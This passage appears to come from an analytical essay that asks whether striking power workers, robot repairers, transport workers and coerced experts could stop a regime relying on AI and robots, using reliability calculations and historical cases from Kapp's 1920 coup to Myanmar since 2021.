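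The effect of a strike by line crews depends partly on the weather. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average customer lost power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes. Without major events, the average is usually about two hours a year, from roughly one interruption. At that rate, if every interruption lasted until the crews returned to work, about 22 per cent of customers would have no power after three months and 39 per cent after six. If operators could end half of the interruptions by remote switching, the figures would fall to 12 and 22 per cent.

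A regime might be able to tolerate this, because it does not need to supply every customer. Local lines serving homes and shops fail most often, whereas a large data centre usually connects to the high-voltage network. If the regime's essential sites account for a twentieth of the repair work, 6,000 loyal line workers could do it while everyone else waited. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, restoring power to nearly everyone took about 11 months, and the island's government stayed in office. That government had help from the mainland and was not facing a revolt, so the case is only weak evidence about a regime that deliberately left people without power.

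Of these groups, control-room operators and plant staff are the most likely to pass the test for a veto, because they need to hold out for only days or weeks. They would still fail it if supervisors or AI could take over their work in that time. Line crews would have to hold out longer, and almost all of them would have to refuse.

### Power plants for data centres

A ruler could do without some of these workers by generating electricity next to the data centre. AI companies already do this because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough. Lichtenberg reports a forecast that American data centres will be 45 gigawatts short of power by 2028. One of the developers plans to hire staff in Abilene, including operators for its own turbines.

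A one-gigawatt gas plant and the data centre beside it might need only 300 permanent staff between them, compared with about 185,000 people in the four grid occupations. Paying each of the 300 a million dollars a year would cost the regime $300 million, while the site costs tens of billions to build. The regime could also house them inside the site's fence. Each worker would have a lot of leverage, but the regime would have to win over only a few of them to keep part of the site running.

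Gas turbines also depend on the control room staff and repair crews who keep the gas pipelines running, and on the specialists, often from one of a few manufacturers, who give the turbines a major overhaul every few years. Solar panels and batteries avoid the fuel and most of the moving parts, but they take up a lot of land. Ben Cutler, who led Microsoft's underwater project, suggested pairing a sealed data centre with an offshore wind farm. Such a site might run for months with nobody there, slowly losing servers and wind turbines until someone came to repair them.

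However, on-site power protects only the site. Barracks, water pumps, fuel depots and phone masts would still depend on the public grid unless the regime gave them generators too. The phones and cameras that AI surveillance relies on would also need the grid, so a ruler who let the cities lose power would soon know much less about what people there were doing.

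## Who repairs the robots and moves the goods

Robots that replace line crews or police need repairs too, so a regime stops depending on people only when robots can also find and fix faults in other robots and build replacements. Until then, as in the earlier example of armed robots, the repairers' leverage depends mostly on how often the robots break down. Their leverage also depends on transport, because a repairer can do little without the right part.

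### How many repairers a million robots need

The number of people repairing robots at any moment is

repairers on duty = robots × hours per repair ÷ working hours between faults

Suppose a regime has a million robots that work around the clock. Each has a fault every 200 hours on average, and each repair takes one person two hours. Then 5,000 robots break down every hour, and 10,000 people are repairing them at any moment. Covering every shift of the week takes about 42,000 people. If the robots run for 2,000 hours between faults, the regime needs 1,000 people on duty at any moment, or about 4,200 in all.

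The last column of the table shows how much time better reliability would give the regime during a strike, assuming that faults occur at random and that each one stops the robot.

| Working hours between faults | Repairers on duty | Time until half the robots have stopped, without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 58 days |
| 40,000 | 50 | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 20 | 8 years |

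If repairers can keep refusing to work for 60 days, they can stop almost every robot in the first row and about half of those in the second. Their refusal would have little effect on the robots in the last two rows.

Those two rows use manufacturers' claimed figures for industrial robots. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, quoted claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures and warned that robots at work may be less reliable than their users want. The claims also describe arms that are bolted to a factory floor and repeat the same movements, whereas a humanoid has legs, hands and a battery, and can fall over. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, cable fatigue, degraded seals and people leaning on the robot as other things that shorten its working life.

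### What is known about humanoids' reliability

Humanoid makers do not seem to publish how long their robots run between failures, so estimates have to come from scattered trials. One of the longest was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its second-generation robots worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

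Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, but it names the forearm as the most common point of failure, which suggests there were at least a few. Five failures would mean an average of about 250 hours between them, and two would mean about 625. Both are much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. The whole trial amounted to only 52 days of continuous running, which is too short to show how the robots age.

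The company aimed to finish each cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, place more than 99 per cent of loads correctly, and need no human help during a shift. According to Assembly Magazine, the company did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. The published totals work out at about 72 parts an hour. A robot that kept to the 84-second cycle without stopping would load almost 130, although the production line may have caused many of the pauses.

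In June 2026, Figure's next model, Figure 03, took over putting parts in order for assembly at the same plant, as Boeriu (2026) reported in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*. In October, Figure's chief executive announced that one had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. It had a power cable attached, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The test is encouraging for the legs, which had to last about 216 hours, but it put no load on the hands and forearms, the parts that gave trouble at BMW.

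The Chinese company AgiBot has reported the best results from a production line. Its G2 robot loads 310 tablet computers an hour into a testing machine, and IIoT World reports a success rate above 99.9 per cent, downtime below 4 per cent and a continuous run of more than 140 hours. At that speed, a success rate of exactly 99.9 per cent would mean a failed attempt about every three hours. Most failed attempts need no repair, but someone or something has to clear up after them.

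Small interruptions like these can take as much labour as repairs. In *AutoEval* (2025), a robot arm attempted tasks about 850 times over 24 hours and needed human help three times. If a million robots each needed five minutes of help every eight hours, about 10,400 people would have to be on duty, slightly more than the 10,000 repairers in the first example. Helpers who only have to tell a robot what to do next could work remotely, and an AI might replace them fairly soon. But a person or another robot would have to go to a machine that had fallen over or dropped something behind a shelf.

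Robots' work is interrupted more often in less controlled places. In November 2026, six AgiBot humanoids started a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report that they handled 1,730 tasks and that four of them finished the shift. One of the other two could not get past a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop.

It is also unclear whether better software alone would help much. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports that hardware caused 11 of 20 failures in a robot that plays board games, while perception or reasoning caused the other nine. Hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous use. This was one small laboratory system, but the results fit Lee's view that robots' bodies will still limit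 them after their control software has improved.

### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, about 78 per cent of them from China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the highest figure, citing another Chinese industry report. The counts may differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid.

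Shipping a million humanoid robots would take 20 years at the rate IDC reported, but IDC also found that shipments had grown more than fivefold in a year, and two more years of such growth would bring annual shipments above a million. AgiBot alone had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). American production is much smaller. As of July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed making any robots on its new production line.

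Most of these robots are not replacing workers yet. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Unitree, another large Chinese maker, sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Between 70 and 74 per cent went to universities and research institutions, and only about 9 per cent to industry. UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, said in January 2026 that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. Short battery life is one reason for low output. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* estimates that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, though some can swap batteries in minutes.

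Prices range from roughly $20,000 for simpler models to around $200,000. A regime would have to repair even the cheaper robots, rather than throw them away, until robots become much more reliable or factories make vastly more of them. A million robots with a fault every 2,000 hours would have about 4.4 million faults a year, almost 90 times the number of humanoids that IDC's half-year figure implies for a full year.

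Those factories also need people. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build industrial robots since the early 2000s, and parts of its plant can run for weeks without staff. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) finds that unattended production works best when a plant makes large numbers of the same product, and that a single fixture drifting out of position can disrupt it. Systems that predict equipment failures are mostly still in trials, and many only display a warning for someone to read.

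### Can robots repair robots?

There seems to be no public demonstration of one humanoid finding and repairing a fault in another. The nearest examples cover small parts of the job. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery. *Maintenance automation* (2025) describes a robot arm that unscrewed a cover to change a lubricant and replaced a valve. Self-healing materials can restore some functions after damage, including in artificial tendons and grippers (Dam, *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient*, 2026). If humanoids could already maintain each other, there would be little demand for the "robot ambulance" that a Japanese company introduced in September 2026 to repair humanoids where they work (Euronews, *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs*, 2026).

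To replace a forearm, a robot would have to open a tightly packed casing, unplug flexible cables, fit the new part and reconnect everything. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* assessed a similar task, connecting cables inside a desktop computer, and found that no robot had attempted the whole task. One system inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoids can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. Flexible cables are harder to insert than rigid plugs, but the sockets on the battery packs are easy to reach and always in the same place.

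Other evidence that robots can match human hands is even weaker. Epoch AI found that robots doing precise work were typically three to five times slower than people, and that makers rarely showed them handling unfamiliar objects. One leading company's robots succeeded about half the time on a set of tasks that included turning a key. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), 53 of 100 attempts at simulated household tasks failed, and 47 of those failures came from handling objects. Robots are improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date.

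The speed of repair robots would matter less than the share of faults they could not fix. Suppose robots do 90 per cent of the repairs at a third of human speed, and break down as often as the rest of the fleet. With a fault every 200 hours, a million working robots would need about 28,000 repair robots, which would add less than 3 per cent to the fleet. About 1,030 people would still need to be on duty for the other 10 per cent of repairs. If robots did 99 per cent of the repairs, that number would fall to about 100. These people would handle the hardest repairs and probably have the rarest skills.

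Makers could speed this up by designing robots that are easy to repair. Figure says it removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist after its experience at BMW. If a robot could unclip a faulty forearm and attach a new one in ten minutes, it would not have to diagnose anything inside. A few specialists, or machines built for that one job, could then repair the forearm in a central workshop.

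People who repair robots would probably be easier to replace than substation technicians. Robots of the same model are nearly identical, each records its movements, and the maker can use a fault in one to learn about all the others. This suits AI-directed labour, because the AI would have accurate drawings and records of thousands of previous repairs to learn from. Engineers at the robots' maker would be harder to replace, particularly if only they could change the robots' control software. A foreign maker could also refuse to supply updates, whatever the regime's own technicians decided.

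### How automated transport is

Robots and other machines are much better at moving between places than at handling objects. Epoch AI reports that companies already use autonomous robots to deliver food and carry goods through warehouses, but that robots for most handling tasks are still limited to the laboratory. Transport involves a lot of both moving and handling goods. The shares and times in the table are rough judgements.

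| Stage | Share automated in 2026 | What people still do | When shortages would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance driving | Well under 1 per cent | Nearly all driving, roadside repairs, trips to and from depots | Within days for fuel and fresh food |
| Ports | Under a tenth of container capacity | Secure containers, operate many cranes, repair equipment | Within weeks for most imports |
| Rail freight | Close to zero outside mining railways | Drive and inspect trains, couple wagons, direct traffic | Within days or weeks for fuel and chemicals |
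| Warehouses | Perhaps a quarter have some robots, and very few run without staff | Pack, handle awkward items, free stuck machines | Within days for food and medicine |
| Loading and unloading | A few per cent | Most mixed, fragile or irregular loads | As soon as vehicles start to queue |

#### Long-distance driving

Driverless lorries began carrying freight commercially between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Motorways suit them because they have few pedestrians or junctions. The lorries can also keep going beyond the 11 hours that American rules allow a human driver. Companies often plan to use them between depots near motorways, with people driving the first and last few miles. People also have to check the loads, change burst tyres and deal with accidents.

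In October 2021, when Britain was short of tanker drivers, about 200 military personnel helped deliver petrol, half of them as drivers. They needed only a few days of extra training. A national strike in the United States would be a much bigger problem. The country has more than two million drivers of heavy lorries, and a typical licence course takes several weeks. If a regime could survive on a fifth of normal road freight, it would still need around 400,000 drivers, or perhaps 200,000 driverless lorries.

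Drivers have leverage because fuel and food run out quickly without deliveries. In September 2000, protesters against fuel taxes blockaded British refineries and depots, few tanker drivers went past them, and within about a week most petrol stations were dry. A regime that began training replacement drivers on the first day of a strike would be too late. To withstand a strike, it could train soldiers beforehand, store fuel for its own vehicles or keep one driver in five at work. With so many drivers spread over thousands of companies, some would probably accept a bonus to keep working.

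#### Ports and railways

Containers come in standard sizes, which makes it easier to automate the cranes and vehicles that move them. But the International Transport Forum counted only 53 automated container terminals in 2021, with about 4 per cent of world capacity. People still repair the cranes. They also fasten containers to the ship and release them, which involves climbing over stacks and handling heavy metal rods.

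Dockers are fewer than lorry drivers and much better organised. In October 2024, about 47,000 American dockers struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas over pay and automation. Crane operators take months to train, so a regime would need to keep some of them working or use the most automated terminals. However, companies usually hold weeks of stock, and a regime could give food and military cargo priority. A 60-day strike could seriously damage a country that depends on imports, but would have much less effect on one that grows its own food and makes its own parts.

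Trains should be easier to automate than lorries because they run on tracks under central control. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, on its own railway with little other traffic. Ordinary freight trains cross roads, share lines with passenger trains and collect wagons from many customers. If a brake hose fails, someone may have to walk a mile or more along the train to find it.

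The United States has roughly 30,000 locomotive engineers, who usually need at least a year of training and have to learn each route. The few thousand dispatchers who direct trains are harder to replace quickly because they need to know the territory too. Like operators in electricity control rooms, they do desk work that AI might learn from records. Until the regime trusted AI to do this work, a dispatchers' strike could stop trains even if the engineers were willing to work. Lorries could take over some urgent deliveries but would need many more drivers, since one freight train can carry as much as several hundred lorries.

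#### Warehouses and loading docks

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, though Epoch AI notes that most have limited autonomy. Many carry shelves across floors Amazon has closed to people. Its newer Vulcan arm picks up items as different as bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for help when it cannot handle something. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent.

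That difference has a large effect on staffing. A warehouse that moves a million items a day would have 10,000 failures a day at 99 per cent reliability. If a person can deal with each failure in a minute, the warehouse needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 99.9 per cent it needs about two. The remaining work takes little training, so soldiers or unemployed people could take it over within days. A regime would find warehouses without robots harder to staff because they need so many people, but it could close most of them and concentrate its essential goods in a few.

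Loading docks vary more. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but a worker has to bring it to the right container. Boxes are also easier to unload than loose pipes, drums of chemicals or a machine that needs a crane, and a lorry may deliver these to a building site with no loading dock. A regime could rebuild its own bases and data centres for robots first, since it has more control over them than over its suppliers.

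### Spare parts

Every repair crew depends on transport when it runs out of parts. A robot sits idle until the missing part arrives, though the wait adds no work to the repair. The table shows the share of robots working at any time if each fault needs a part and a two-hour repair.

| Wait for the part | Fault every 200 working hours | Fault every 2,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
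| One day | 88 per cent | 99 per cent |
| One week | 54 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Thirty days | 22 per cent | 73 per cent |

If the robots were unreliable, a week's delay in getting parts would almost halve the robot workforce. Late deliveries would also hold up data centres waiting for pumps and power-line crews waiting for transformers.

However, delivering small parts takes few people. In the first example, a million robots have 120,000 faults a day. If each fault requires a two-kilogram part, the total is 240 tonnes, or 12 large lorry loads. If a van driver can make 100 deliveries a day, about 1,200 drivers could take the parts to the robots. Almost any regime could find that many, and it could fly urgent parts over a blocked road or port. But moving very large equipment, such as a power transformer, may require special vehicles and a crew that knows how to use them.

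Making the parts is a more serious problem. Humanoid joints commonly use harmonic reducers, compact gears that let a small motor move a limb slowly and with force. Each robot has 20 to 40 of them. Interesting Engineering cites an estimate that one Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, has 80 to 85 per cent of the world market and the Chinese company Leaderdrive about 10 per cent. China has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for processing the magnets used in powerful motors.

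If 5 per cent of the reducers in a million robots wore out each year, the regime would need one to two million replacements a year. Leaderdrive's latest investment is meant to add capacity for one million a year. A regime in China could get most parts from its own factories, while one elsewhere would have to buy them abroad, build up a large stock or start making them itself. AI might help design simpler gears, but the regime would still need precise machine tools and people who could keep them accurate.

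A regime could also strip broken robots for parts. Suppose each robot has a fault every 200 hours, and one fault in ten needs a part that nobody can supply. Without salvaged parts, half the robots would be out of action after 58 days. If these faults were spread evenly over ten kinds of part, each abandoned robot would still have usable parts of the other nine kinds, and it would take about 19 months to lose half the robots. But if most robots fail at the forearm, as Figure's did at BMW, few of the abandoned ones would have working forearms to salvage.

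Engineers who make gears, magnets and control electronics are therefore a small group that would be hard to replace, and many of them live outside any one ruler's territory. But a good stock of parts could keep a regime going for years without them. Drivers and warehouse workers could cause shortages within days by stopping work, but a regime could train substitutes in weeks and would need only a fraction of the usual number. Robot repairers fall in between. If humanoids prove as unreliable as the first example assumes, tens of thousands of technicians could stop most of the fleet in about two weeks, before a regime could train many replacements.

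## What happened when essential workers refused to serve a regime

The calculations so far assume that workers who could stop a regime would refuse to work, and would keep refusing when the regime tried to force them back. Over the past century, several groups have tried to stop a regime or government this way, and the table covers six cases. The Northern Ireland case was a strike against an elected government, but it is still good evidence of how quickly a state can lose the ability to run its own services.

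| Case | Who stopped work | What failed first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 1920 | Most workers in Berlin, and ministry officials | Trains, electricity and gas, within a day or two | The coup collapsed after four days |
| Northern Ireland, May 1974 | Power workers, then much of industry | Electricity, on the first day | The government fell on the 14th day |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Oil workers, and bank, customs and power staff | Oil exports, then fuel at home | The Shah left after about three months |
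| Serbia, autumn 2000 | Coal miners | Electricity, within a few days | The president conceded after a week |
| Belarus, 2020 | Some workers at large state companies | Output at a few plants, for some days | The president survived |
| Myanmar, from 2021 | Health, school, bank, rail and power staff | Hospitals, banks and trains, within weeks | The army kept power and fought a civil war |

### Berlin without power or officials

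On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the army would not defend it. General Hans von Seeckt ruled out intervention because "troops do not shoot at other troops", according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*.

The trade unions called a general strike at 11 that morning. Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch* quotes the historian Chris Harman, who wrote that trains, electricity and gas had stopped within 24 hours, although the next day was a Sunday. German History in Documents and Images dates the full standstill to Monday the 15th, by which time the water supply had failed too. Kapp threatened to shoot strikers, but they stayed on strike, and he gave up on the 17th.

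During Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany, officials refused to carry out his orders, and the Reichsbank, the country's central bank, refused to pay his men. Any cashier could have counted out the money, but the coup's leaders needed the bank to accept their authority to ask for it. AI could write a new ruler's orders and keep the accounts, but the ruler would still face this problem wherever a person has to approve the payment. Historians cannot easily tell whether the officials or the striking workers mattered more, because both groups acted within the same four days.

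Strikes continued in some industrial areas after Kapp had gone, but they failed. In the Ruhr, many workers had taken up arms. The army, which had refused to fire on the coup's soldiers, crushed the rising and killed more than a thousand people.

### Power stations the army could not run

In 1974 Protestant and Catholic parties were sharing power in Northern Ireland's government, and many Protestants wanted to end the arrangement. A new body, the Ulster Workers' Council, called a strike for 15 May. *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, records that the response was poor at first and many people went to work as usual.

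Billy Kelly, one of the organisers, had already recruited power station workers, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*. Power cuts began at 7am and several large factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. A fairly small group had sent home thousands of people who had not decided to strike. By the sixth day, the power stations were running at about a third of normal output.

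Ministers learned on the fourth day that the army could not run the power stations by itself. They could not make much use of willing workers either. About 40 per cent of the staff at Coolkeeragh power station, near Derry, were reporting for work, but cabinet minutes described by Phoenix in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* record a warning that the Ballylumford station would close down completely if those people were allowed to work. Unlike in the earlier power grid example, where every worker who stayed at work helped the regime by the same amount, the strikers' hold over one plant in Northern Ireland limited the government's use of non-strikers at another.

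On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations. According to *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), by the socialist group Workers' Liberty, less oil moved in the first few hours than under the strikers' permit system. More power workers walked out in response, and the technical staff still at Ballylumford could keep it going for only about another 24 hours. The head of the government and his Unionist colleagues resigned on 28 May. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, later implied to the historian Gordon Gillespie that the strikers had been able to supply more fuel and electricity than he could.

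Armed loyalist groups helped the power workers by blocking roads, hijacking vehicles and frightening people into staying at home. The British government also held back from using much force, and it could easily go back to governing the province from London. A dictator would have had more to lose and might have tried harder to arrest the power workers or force them back to work. Even so, the soldiers and police obeyed their orders throughout but could not run the power stations.

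### Iran's oil workers

Iran's oil workers could cut off the Shah's income and the country's fuel. Strikes spread through the oilfields and refineries in October 1978, and production soon fell from nearly six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. In November the Shah appointed a military government, which sent troops to the oilfields and threatened the strikers with dismissal and arrest. Most went back, and output recovered for a few weeks, but they walked out again in December. By the end of the month Iran was exporting no oil and producing too little for its own needs, and people were queuing for heating fuel.

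The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, about three weeks after oil exports stopped. Losing five million barrels a day at about $13 each cost the country some $65 million a day, which foreign reserves of roughly $12 billion would have covered for six months. But fuel had already run short, staff in banks, customs offices and power stations were also on strike, and millions of people had marched against him.

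Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution, sent a committee to the oilfields to arrange enough production for domestic use. The Ulster strikers had issued permits for petrol and lists of essential services. By restoring part of a supply, strikers can limit the hardship that might turn the public against them, and they begin to look like a government.

The monarchy fell less than a month after the Shah left Iran. Conscripts were already deserting when, on 9 February 1979, air force technicians at a base in Tehran declared their support for Khomeini. The imperial guard attacked them, they and their supporters seized weapons, and two days later the generals announced that the army was neutral. The technicians had maintained advanced American aircraft, much as others might one day maintain a ruler's armed drones. But they helped end the regime by fighting it, and it fell too quickly for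 a lack of aircraft repairs to make a difference.

### Two strikes at the same Serbian mine

Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, refused to accept defeat in the election of 24 September 2000. Five days later, miners at the Kolubara coalfield south of Belgrade stopped work. Reports put their number between 4,000 and 7,500, and their coal fueled about half of Serbia's electricity generation. By 2 October, three of the six generators at the main power station had shut down, according to Reuters' *YUGOSLAVIA* (2000). The next day, RFE/RL (2000) reported power cuts in four cities.

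The government tried to break the strike. It gave the miners compulsory work orders, which allowed it to sack anyone who disobeyed, and the head of the army went to the mine to urge them back. The Militant, an American socialist weekly that interviewed the strikers, reported that prosecutors charged all 11 members of the strike committee with sabotage. It also reported a threat to bring in miners from Kosovo, which failed when their union told them not to go. At one pit in the Kostolac coalfield, only seven of 3,000 miners turned up for work, according to IWPR's *Police Lines Crumble Before Miners*.

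On 4 October about 800 police moved into the Kolubara mine. Thousands of supporters arrived in buses, cars and lorries and pushed through the lines of police, who backed down. *The fearless strikers who finally turned the tide* (Crawshaw, 2000) describes some officers still wandering around the mine with no idea how to run it. A huge crowd seized the parliament building in Belgrade on 5 October, and Milošević conceded the next day.

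Power station workers struck for two days, then went back so that homes would not lose their supply, and most of Serbia still had electricity for much of the day. *Otpor and the Struggle for Democracy in Serbia (1998-2000)* (Kurtz, 2018) describes the nationwide general strike as ineffective at first. The miners clearly did more damage than most other strikers, but Milošević fell because his police and soldiers would not fight for him. There had been signs of this from the beginning. The Irish Times' *Serbian miners turn against Milosevic* carried unofficial reports that a local police chief had refused the mine managers' request to intervene.

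Kolubara's workers had less success seven years earlier. On 29 December 1993, 17,000 of them went on strike over pay, for the fifth time that year, and again there were power cuts throughout Serbia. *Miners on Strike* (Todorovic, 1994) reported that the authorities broke the strike, largely through a campaign on state television. The miners had the same role in the electricity supply both times, and a winter strike should have been more disruptive. In 2000, though, they had an election result to defend and tens of thousands of people willing to stand between them and the police.

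### Belarus and Myanmar

In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote in the Belarusian presidential election, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. Workers walked out at state companies that made tractors, heavy vehicles and potash fertiliser, and at one factory they shouted at Lukashenko to leave. But many of their colleagues kept working, and most plants were running fairly normally again within a week or two. The opposition called a national strike for 26 October, but it stopped few large factories.

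Lukashenko mostly relied on dismissals and arrests. Most Belarusians work on short fixed-term contracts, so managers could easily get rid of strikers. When staff at state television walked out, Russians took over some of their jobs. By the end of the year police had detained more than 30,000 people. Russia promised a $1.5 billion loan and said it had a police force ready to send, so Lukashenko had replacements in reserve even for his enforcers.

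The strikers also did work that a ruler can go without for months, such as building tractors, while the people who ran the power stations and the gas network largely stayed at work. Belarus is therefore good evidence that an isolated strike in a large industry will fail, but we can learn little from it about what essential workers could have done.

Myanmar is much harder to reconcile with the idea that essential workers can stop a regime by refusing to work. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, doctors and nurses stopped work within days, and teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and power staff followed. Most trains stopped running, most private bank branches closed, and people queued for hours to withdraw cash. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18 per cent in the year to September 2021.

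Myanmar's generals largely endured the disruption the strike caused. They limited how much cash people could withdraw, suspended more than 125,000 teachers and left public hospitals badly short of staff. In Yangon, police drove railway workers and their families out of company housing. When households stopped paying for electricity in support of the strike, soldiers accompanied the bill collectors. Troops also shot protesters, killing more than a thousand people by August 2021.

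The strikers could not stop the army's income from offshore gas, which earned the state more than a billion dollars a year. Foreign companies ran the fields with small crews. The French company Total said in 2021 that it would continue production at its field, partly because the army might otherwise subject the company's staff to forced labour. Total withdrew in 2022, and a Thai company took over the field. The employer decided whether work continued, as it would for the foreign engineers who service chip-making machines.

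Most soldiers stayed loyal. They lived with their families in separate compounds, and the army had its own schools, hospitals, banks and businesses, so they suffered less from the strikes than other people did. Several thousand soldiers and police changed sides or deserted in the first two years, too few to stop the army from functioning. The opposition then turned to war, and by 2024 the army had lost large parts of the country to armed groups. It still held the capital in late 2025, when it organised elections without the main opposition party.

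### Why some rulers fell

Reserve time explains part of the difference. Kapp needed the ministries and the central bank on his first day because he had no organisation of his own that could do their work. Myanmar's generals had one that could feed, pay and treat their soldiers while the rest of the country went without, so they could hold out longer than the strikers' savings lasted. A ruler with AI might try to copy them by supplying a few well-guarded bases and data centres and letting everything else decay.

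The loyalty of enforcers explains more of these outcomes. The rulers of Belarus and Myanmar stayed in power and kept the loyalty of their enforcers, while the Shah and Milošević lost both. Kapp had only part of the army on his side, and Berlin's security police had turned against him by the time he gave up. Northern Ireland is the exception, because the government fell even though the soldiers and police obeyed.

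However, strikes and defections are hard to separate, because a strike can cause soldiers to defect. As Davidson explained, soldiers in a coup act on guesses about which side will win, and they can all see from a blackout that the ruler has lost control of something important. The Kolubara strike also gave the crowd a place to gather and the police an early chance to back down in public, so by the time of the march on Belgrade, everyone knew that the police could retreat.

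Robots would not take a blackout as a sign that the ruler was losing, or hesitate because they had relatives among the protesters. Strikers facing a ruler with automated enforcers would therefore have to rely on material damage alone, and these cases offer little evidence that it would be enough. Milošević fell while half of his main power station was still running, and the Shah fell with months of foreign reserves left. Northern Ireland is the only case in which the government gave up mainly because essential services were about to fail.

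### Can rulers force skilled people to do good work?

The most successful forced specialists were probably the aircraft designers in Soviet prisons. From the late 1920s, the secret police put arrested engineers to work in special design bureaus. In one of the first, Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich designed the I-5, a fighter that first flew in 1930. Soviet factories built about 800 of them. A later bureau held Andrei Tupolev, Vladimir Petlyakov and many of the country's other leading designers. Their work there led to the Tu-2 and Pe-2 bombers. The Pe-2 became one of the main Soviet bombers of the Second World War, with more than 11,000 built.

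This counts against the earlier idea that force works poorly on people with scarce knowledge, since few people in the Soviet Union knew as much about aircraft as Tupolev. But his jailers used rewards as well as threats. The designers had better food and beds than prisoners in the labour camps, knew they could be sent to those camps if they failed, and could hope for release if an aircraft flew well. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. Test flights also showed quite soon whether a design worked, so the police could judge it without understanding it.

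These engineers were not strikers, either. The police had arrested them on invented charges, and most still wanted their country to have good aircraft, especially after Germany invaded. Designers who hoped the regime would fall might have behaved very differently. We also cannot know what the same people would have built if they had been free. The purges killed other specialists, including two leaders of the Soviet rocket institute, and their work was lost altogether.

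Germany used forced labour on a far larger scale. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, roughly a quarter of the workforce. The historian Ulrich Herbert, among others, has collected wartime estimates of their output. Western European workers typically produced 80 to 100 per cent as much as Germans in similar jobs, and Soviet prisoners of war in coal mines about half as much. Hunger accounts for much of the difference, since output rose where employers fed people better. The estimates show that a regime can force people to supply labour, but they are much weaker evidence that it can force them to apply their knowledge or take care, because they measure quantity and most of these workers had German foremen.

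The V-2 missile provides more evidence about quality. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built it in tunnels, alongside German engineers and skilled workers, and about 20,000 of the camp's prisoners died. Output rose from about 50 missiles in January 1944 to more than 600 a month from that September, according to Michael Neufeld, a historian of the programme. Many early missiles were defective. The SS hanged some 200 prisoners it accused of sabotage, and some sabotage certainly took place. But the workers were also starving and badly trained, and engineers were still changing the design. Historians cannot say how many faults each cause produced, and the camp's guards could not tell either. It is difficult to tell a reluctant repair worker from an unlucky one for the same reason.

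The clearest example of experts withholding their skills comes from a workshop in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, where the SS made Jewish prisoners, some of them printers and engravers, forge British banknotes. They produced nearly nine million, many good enough to fool banks. The SS then ordered them to forge dollars. According to survivors, the prisoners delayed this for months because they expected to die when the work was finished, and by early 1945 they had made only a few samples. These accounts are hard to check, and dollars were also harder to copy. If the accounts are right, the delay worked because the guards did not know how long the work should take.

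A ruler may need reluctant experts only until others have learned from them. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists to its territory, including engineers who had worked on the V-2. It had its own engineers study their work, kept the Germans away from its most secret projects and sent most of them home during the 1950s.

The evidence suggests that rulers can force experts to do good work if the results are easy to test and the experts have something to gain. An aircraft prototype is easier to test than routine maintenance. Even the Soviet labour camps, which had enough guards, began paying most prisoners wages in 1950 because threats and hunger had not made them work hard enough.

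### Does position matter more than skill?

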